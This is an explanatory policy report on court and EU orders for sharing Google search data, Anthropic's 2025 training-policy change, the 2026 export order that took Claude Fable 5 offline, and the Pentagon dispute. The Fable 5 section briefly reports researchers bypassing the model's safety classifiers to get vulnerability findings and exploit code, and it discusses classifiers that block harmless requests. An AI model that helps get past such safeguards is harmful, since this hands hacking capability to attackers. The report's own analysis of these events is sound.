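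AI developers can receive the data too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), published with the final judgment on 5 December, extended the remedy to AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. A recipient must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete in search or search advertising. Google wanted recipients to prove this again every year. The government called that "red tape", but Mehta agreed with Google because an audit catches misuse only after it has happened. He named OpenAI among the companies that would have no trouble renewing their status.

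Mehta wrote that even with the safeguards, the data was "still likely to contain highly sensitive information about individual users". Google had warned that a recipient might resell the data for a quick profit, violating users' privacy and Google's terms of service. The government's lawyers could not describe a situation in which resale would be appropriate. Mehta barred recipients from selling or sharing the data unless the court or a technical committee allows it. The privacy argument was easy to accept here because resale would not have helped anyone compete with Google.

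Recipients may use the data only to serve users through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product. Mehta said that "serving" users includes improving algorithms, as long as the aim is a competitive product. The government had feared it would not. His reading seems to allow a chatbot company to train its search system on the clicks of Google's users. Mehta was stricter about syndication, in which Google supplies search results for a rival to show to the rival's users. He agreed that rivals should not use those results to train large language models.

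### What the European Commission requires

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google since March 2024 to share anonymised search data with other search engines on fair terms. Few companies wanted the data Google offered. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's original method removed between 90% and 100% of unique searches, and Google refused to share the data with AI chatbot providers. After two years of talks, the Commission adopted binding instructions on 16 July 2026.

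| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Clicks and other interactions with search results, in a limited number of releases | Searches, clicks, pages viewed and the position of results, at least seven days after each search |
| AI developers | Eligible if answering general questions is among the product's main functions | Eligible if the chatbot offers search |
| Permitted use | A search engine, search advertising or an AI product | Improving search only; no training of general-purpose AI models, consumer profiling or advertising |
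| Passing the data on | Barred unless the court or committee agrees | Barred |
| Checks | Regular audits and yearly recertification | An independent audit before access, another within six months, then one every year |

To qualify in Europe, a company must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service there over the past year. It must also have offered search in the EU for two years, or be a newer company that has raised more than €50 million. ChatGPT should pass the user threshold easily.

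The Commission has in effect written its own training exclusion into the rules. OpenAI could use the search data to help ChatGPT find better web pages, but not to train the general-purpose model that writes the answers. Search systems also learn from data, though, so other companies may still train ranking software on Europeans' searches. Auditors will have to check that a company that receives the data for search doesn't also use it to train a general-purpose model. The Commission requires recipients to keep the data in a closed environment, separate from their other data, which should make this easier to check.

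### How well the searches are anonymised

Google must first remove usernames, IP addresses and exact times, and separate each person's searches so that nobody can readily connect them. Separating the searches addresses the weakness that exposed the woman in the AOL case. The ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI gave the news publishers lacked this protection because each conversation stayed whole.

Next, Google leaves out unusually long searches and searches containing rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google withholds a search if it includes a word used by fewer than 50 people. This filter should usually remove private people's names, but will often let through the names of celebrities.

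The last step is a technique called k-anonymity. Google makes details such as location less precise, and drops some searches, until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. The grouping makes it hard to identify someone from those details, but it doesn't hide what the person typed, so the filter for rare terms also matters.

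All this makes the data less useful. In a blog post recounted by PPC Land, the privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines gives an example from his own searches. He typed "grand prix", left the results within two seconds, and then searched for "grand prix attack", a chess opening. A search engine's operator can link the two searches and infer that some people who type the first are thinking of chess. A rival would presumably receive them as two unconnected records. Desfontaines has done paid work for the Commission, though he says nobody paid him for the post and the opinions are his own.

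Google says these protections are too weak. Its senior director of competition, Oliver Bethell, said the decision would make the company share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymisation", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026). DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, replied that the anonymisation was robust and that an appeal would only gain Google time.

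Bethell's wording is misleading, because Google does not have to hand over anyone's search history. Google also has a commercial reason to keep the data, and its earlier method protected privacy largely by removing what rivals needed. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* states the basic objection to that method in its title. If only one person has ever searched for a particular bicycle part in a particular colour, the search is unique but reveals very little about who made it.

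Still, others shared Google's concern. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called the plan "one of the biggest risks in Europe this year", and a representative of Brave, which competes with Google in browsers and search, said it would not protect users from re-identification. TechRadar reported both criticisms in the spring, when the Commission had published only a draft, so they don't show whether the final version is safe.

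The Commission says that contracts and audits are needed, in addition to altering the data, to bring the remaining risk down to an "insignificant" level. Recipients must promise not to re-identify anyone, link the searches with other data or keep them beyond a set period. A European who trusted Google with a search will therefore depend partly on the promises of companies they may never have used. Unlike an ordinary privacy pledge, these promises are a condition of getting the data, and an independent auditor must check them. The Commission can also reopen its decision if someone finds a new way to identify users.

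### Where the appeals stand

Google and the US government have both appealed parts of Mehta's decision. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, announced on 16 January that Google had filed its notice of appeal and asked the court to pause some of the remedies during the appeal. Google wants the monopoly ruling reversed, which would remove the basis for the order to share data. The government defends the ruling but objects to Mehta letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026.

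Google challenged the European Commission's decision in the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026. The challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so Google also asked for interim measures, citing a risk of "serious harm" to users' privacy (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December. Unless it intervenes, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

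None of Mehta, the Commission or Wang (in the copyright case) ordered a developer to train on data it had promised to exclude. It is hard to see who would ask for such an order, because people suing a developer want to read its data and competitors want to use the data themselves. The developer has the most to gain from training on more of the data, and it can loosen its own promise without a court.

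### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 28 August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' chats with Claude unless they gave it permission or feedback, or its systems flagged a chat for safety review. That day it began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, saying the data would help it build safer and more capable models. No court or regulator had required Anthropic to relax its policy, so the change was not an override.

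Users could refuse, but Anthropic made agreeing easier. The pop-up for existing users had the training switch already on, beside a prominent button to accept the new terms. To keep using Claude, they had to choose by the eventual deadline of 8 October. Anthropic did announce the change openly, unlike the quiet policy changes FTC staff had warned about.

The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that a user resumed. Someone might have discussed a divorce with Claude in May, under the old policy, then agreed to training and reopened the chat in November. Anthropic could then train on the whole chat, including the messages from May. Users could change the setting later or delete a chat to keep it out of future training.

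Anthropic also extended data retention from 30 days to five years for users who agreed to training, while users who refused kept the 30-day period. Longer retention leaves more data for investigators and litigants to request, so a user's choice about training can also affect what a court can later obtain.

The change did not apply to business customers, including those using Claude for Work or the API. Anthropic's commercial terms still barred the company from training on their content.

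## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic chose to relax its training policy in August 2025, but the US government later overruled another decision that the company wanted to keep. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

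### How Anthropic decided to release the models

Anthropic had been more cautious with an earlier Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and agencies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems. At the time, the company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

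On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners to use in defensive work, and Fable 5, for the public. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking and block the suspicious ones. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. Before the launch, its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic announced Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use".

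No law required Anthropic to ask permission before releasing a model. On 2 June President Donald Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version reportedly allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and officials had not yet published the review procedures. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model before releasing it.

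### Eighteen days offline

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce imposed the licence requirement | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted some users of Mythos 5 | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the requirement | The public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

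The is-informed letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. It covered everyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans in the United States, but it could not check nationality in real time, so it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Its other models stayed online.

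Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and the permission included their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The arrangement resembled Project Glasswing, except that Anthropic now needed the government's approval for each partner.

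Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said the company was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad, although no licence rule required it to any longer. The European Union was among those waiting. Chatham House notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost that access within days.

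### What the directive displaced

The order overrode Anthropic's decision, made under its own safety rules, that Fable 5 was fit for release. It did not force Anthropic to break a safety promise, because a safety framework commits a developer to withhold a model in some circumstances, and keeping a model offline cannot breach that commitment. But such a framework also leaves the developer to decide when a model is safe enough, and for 18 days the government made that decision instead, using a standard it had not published.

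The company also had to stop supplying Fable 5 to customers who had paid for it and built products on it. One customer later told a court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model. The promise to supply the model was an ordinary commercial one, unrelated to safety or privacy. Few AI contracts specified what should happen if the government took a model offline.

A developer that pledges to withdraw a dangerous model still decides what evidence counts and how much danger justifies withdrawal. It can also fit the remedy to the danger, as Anthropic did in April when it limited Mythos to organisations defending their own systems. The directive fitted its stated danger badly, because it prohibited a Canadian security engineer from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. If Anthropic had been worried about hacking, it could have blocked hacking requests from all users and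 left the rest of the model running.

However, a developer that judges its own product has a reason to be lenient. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this, saying it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

### The argument over how dangerous Fable 5 was

The government acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

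According to Sacks, whose account appears in the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lutnick was more specific in his letter, writing that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

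Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick, so it used several layers of defence. One was monitoring, for which it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic said that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one.

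Anthropic's best evidence came at the end of June. It tested other models on the same tasks and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If that is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter to the government that, according to Spencer Fane's summary, called the threat overstated.

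But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and its first public statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers found. Officials could reasonably worry about what a better-resourced attacker would find next, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a bypass that works for a wide range of attacks.

A later finding by the government's own experts did more to weaken its case. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the directive. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. That assessment of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency that left 90 minutes to comply.

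It also remains unclear how much warning Anthropic had. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic attributed the directive to "a misunderstanding". On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick when the Commerce Department had first raised its concerns, whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond, and whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

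That last question mattered because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in their dispute over military use, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason for the order, so this does not prove that they acted out of spite. But if hacking ability was the problem, it is difficult to see why only Anthropic's models needed a licence.

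### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict what American companies send abroad. The rules also cover some transfers inside the country, known as deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in Chicago, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

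- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

The largest legal difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 never receive it. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the servers. Commerce's export bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and the opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law. This suggests that the department did not already have that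 power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt.

Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology behind it. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule covers the source code that programmers write but not the finished program, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to the code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as a release of the model just because a rival could laboriously use them to copy it.

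Rozenshtein suggested a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such software might therefore itself be an export, and the answer does reach the user. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. A ban on every answer would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

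Another problem is that the military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the directive applied to every foreign national. Commerce has often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

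The House members also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies or given public notice, both of which the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". The published text makes the legal basis look weaker. Commerce's case is strongest for the model weights, and so for the foreign employees at Anthropic who handle them, but much weaker for a customer in Toronto typing questions into Fable 5.

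### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, had built Fable 5 into its platform and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the directive and saying it would seek an injunction against enforcement, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

Legion did not blame Anthropic, which was not a party to the lawsuit. "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access," Legion wrote in the complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that no existing category of controlled goods covers models in the cloud. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from a separate law on economic sanctions.

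Commerce withdrew the directive a week later. No ruling or dismissal in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The withdrawal probably weakened the case, because courts are reluctant to rule on a directive that no longer affects anyone. Legion could respond that Lutnick had expressly kept the power to reinstate the directive.

Anthropic itself did not sue. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might learn from this, since negotiation may produce faster and better results than litigation. Anthropic's negotiations took 18 days, less time than most lawsuits. The drawback is that no judge has decided whether Commerce had the authority it claimed, and the next developer to receive such a letter will have to take the same threat seriously.

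### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June records three commitments by Anthropic:

- It will proactively detect and address security risks.
- It will work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing its current and future models.
- It will inform the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic published a longer list the same day. It promised to give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to assign staff to help with testing. It also promised to report serious bypasses quickly, provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also interrupts programmers'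 harmless work more often.

The exact terms behind the three commitments remain secret. In its public list, Anthropic did not say how long evaluators would have with a new model or what would happen if they objected to a launch. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government has only a right to test a model for, say, two weeks, or something closer to a right to stop its release.

Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The models could therefore go offline again even if Anthropic keeps every commitment. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

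The order also affected users' privacy. While the models were offline, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports, presumably to comply with the order. Users might now have to tell the company their nationality because of an order that lasted less than three weeks.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received no such letter but still delayed the broad release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released the models to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, called the limited launch a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability" in the coming weeks.

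OpenAI announced a wide release in July after further talks. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Altman called the process "very productive" and that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. But in June, OpenAI had called the government's reviews unsustainable.

This is a borderline case of an override. OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-5.6 to everyone sooner if the government had not intervened, but the government made only a request, with no legal instrument behind it. OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the concern, and it may also have been influenced by what happened to a competitor two weeks earlier. Altman hinted at the wider pressure when he said that developers need to be confident in their safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

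The White House's position let it influence the launch without taking responsibility. If officials never formally approve or reject a model, the developer has no decision to challenge in court and the public has no official reasons to examine. In September a nonprofit ethics watchdog sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

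### Whether the resulting promises are voluntary

No statute requires Anthropic to keep the commitments it made on 30 June, so in the narrowest sense they are voluntary. Anthropic also had its own reasons to make some of them. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and two days before the directive its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The company therefore needed little pressure to offer early access.

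Amodei had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", which Anthropic did not get. It made its promises to the department that had taken two of its most valuable products offline and could do so again. The products were still offline at the time. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying in September that the administration now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." His remark sounds more like a description of compliance than of a voluntary pledge.

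Anthropic made some of these promises under more pressure than others. It would probably have continued pre-release testing and joint research in some form anyway. Whether it would have added the new classifier is less clear, because it maintained that the bypass was harmless and admitted that blocking it would inconvenience legitimate users. Asking the government which partners may have Mythos 5 looks least voluntary, since Anthropic had chosen them itself in April.

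The commitments resemble the terms of a settlement, which makes them harder to abandon than an ordinary pledge that a company can drop in a blog post. People who distrust self-regulation may see this as progress. But only the government can enforce the commitments. Customers and the public do not know the full terms, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic is complying or whether officials are asking for more than it agreed to.

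The available penalty is also extreme. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Martijn Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks both a trusted process for evaluating these risks and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. If Anthropic reported a bypass a few days late, Commerce could overlook the delay or threaten another shutdown. Officials could also use that threat as leverage in a dispute unrelated to security. Developers are free to decline the review described in the June executive order, but after the Fable 5 shutdown, a developer would have to be very confident to do so.

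## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

A few months before Anthropic made its commitments to the Commerce Department, it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Anthropic has kept both limits, and has won in court against one designation and lost against the other.

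### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic gave these users a looser usage policy than the public. By January 2026 Anthropic let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The second prohibition covers weapons that fire without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, which the government did not dispute, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

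Amodei explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. A model could go through records on millions of people, far more than an analyst could read.

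Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Once it supplies the model, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude to track protesters, Anthropic would probably never have found out.

For a long time the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's limits on military use as a danger. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

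### The case for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and weapons.

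The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can remove the officials who decide how the military fights, and Congress and the courts can restrain them, but Amodei is not an elected official. If every supplier could add its own rules, what the military may do would depend on which company's software it had bought. Commanders also cannot easily plan to use a tool if its maker may object to the plan. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, objected to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

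As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Nobody would want an officer under attack to wait for that call, but Anthropic was offering a way to get exceptions, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other role in operations. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

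Amodei accepted much of the Pentagon's principle. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not stop the military from doing anything lawful with another company's model, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic. The argument from democracy supports the Pentagon's right to insist on its clause and buy elsewhere, but it is a much weaker justification for punishing a company that declines to sell on those terms.

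### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar the company from working with the department, its affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

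Amodei refused publicly two days later, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would stop a hotel chain that housed soldiers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

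Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The table shows how the measures have fared in court.

| Measure | What it did | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
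| Designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law first enacted in the 2011 National Defense Authorization Act | Barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' defence work | An appeals court in Washington upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

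More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the measures. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

### Why the threats contradicted each other

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to prioritise orders for national defence. Using it against Anthropic would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security, while designating the company a supply chain risk meant treating Claude as too dangerous to keep. Lin took this contradiction as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

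The Pentagon could try to reconcile the two positions by arguing that Claude was valuable but Anthropic was unreliable, so the department had to either take control of the supply or end it. That argument works if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would withdraw its service during a war, because an order to keep supplying Claude would address that fear. But in court the government came to rely on the fear that Anthropic would secretly tamper with a future model, and forcing an unwilling company to build that model would increase the danger. Hegseth's announcement had the same flaw, since he declared Anthropic a national security risk and in the same post told it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

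Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would also have weakened its power to withdraw the model, and many safety promises depend on a developer having that power. If Anthropic discovered that Claude regularly mistook ambulances for military vehicles, it could not switch off the copies already on the Pentagon's systems. It could still refuse to renew the contract or provide the next version, but an order under the Act might have removed those options too. By contrast, the Commerce Department's export order in June forced Anthropic to withdraw models that it considered safe.

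It is unclear whether the Act reaches that far. Making a company deliver an existing product sooner is different from making it sell on terms it has always refused. If Claude's training also led it to refuse some tasks, Anthropic might have had to retrain the model as well as remove a clause from its contract. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide the question. Trump made a similar threat when he warned Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

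### The judgment in California

On 9 March Anthropic sued in federal court in San Francisco over the section 3252 designation and the two public orders. Lin suspended all three on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case continues. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause of the injunction, and both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the court in Washington ruled. On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

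Lin held first that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Before his public refusal, Amodei had published an essay about surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and discussed both subjects with The New York Times in February. To show that officials were punishing this speech, Lin quoted Hegseth, who had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and a four-page memo by Michael that contained the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

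The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in place for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He probably would not have wanted a deal with a company he believed might sabotage the military.

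This part of the judgment could still be challenged. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted the clause. That looks like punishment for refusing a contract term rather than for discussing it publicly. Lin pointed out that nobody had raised a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. This suggests that publicity mattered, but it does not establish whether Anthropic would have avoided designation by refusing privately.

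Her second ground was due process. The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to notify a company and hear its response before designating it a security risk and taking away its right to compete for contracts. The government can skip these steps in an emergency, but Lin found none. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

A hearing might have corrected Michael's mistaken warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic showed that it had no such access, and the government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. That worry is reasonable, since nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The Pentagon also tests each new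 version and decides when to install it, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before acting.

Lin's third ground was the wording of section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a contract term that a supplier states openly. She reasoned that a company does not become a potential enemy by asking difficult questions or being stubborn in negotiations.

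Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and explain to Congress which ones he had considered, but his letters to the congressional committees did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

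Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin ruled for several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The ruling in Washington

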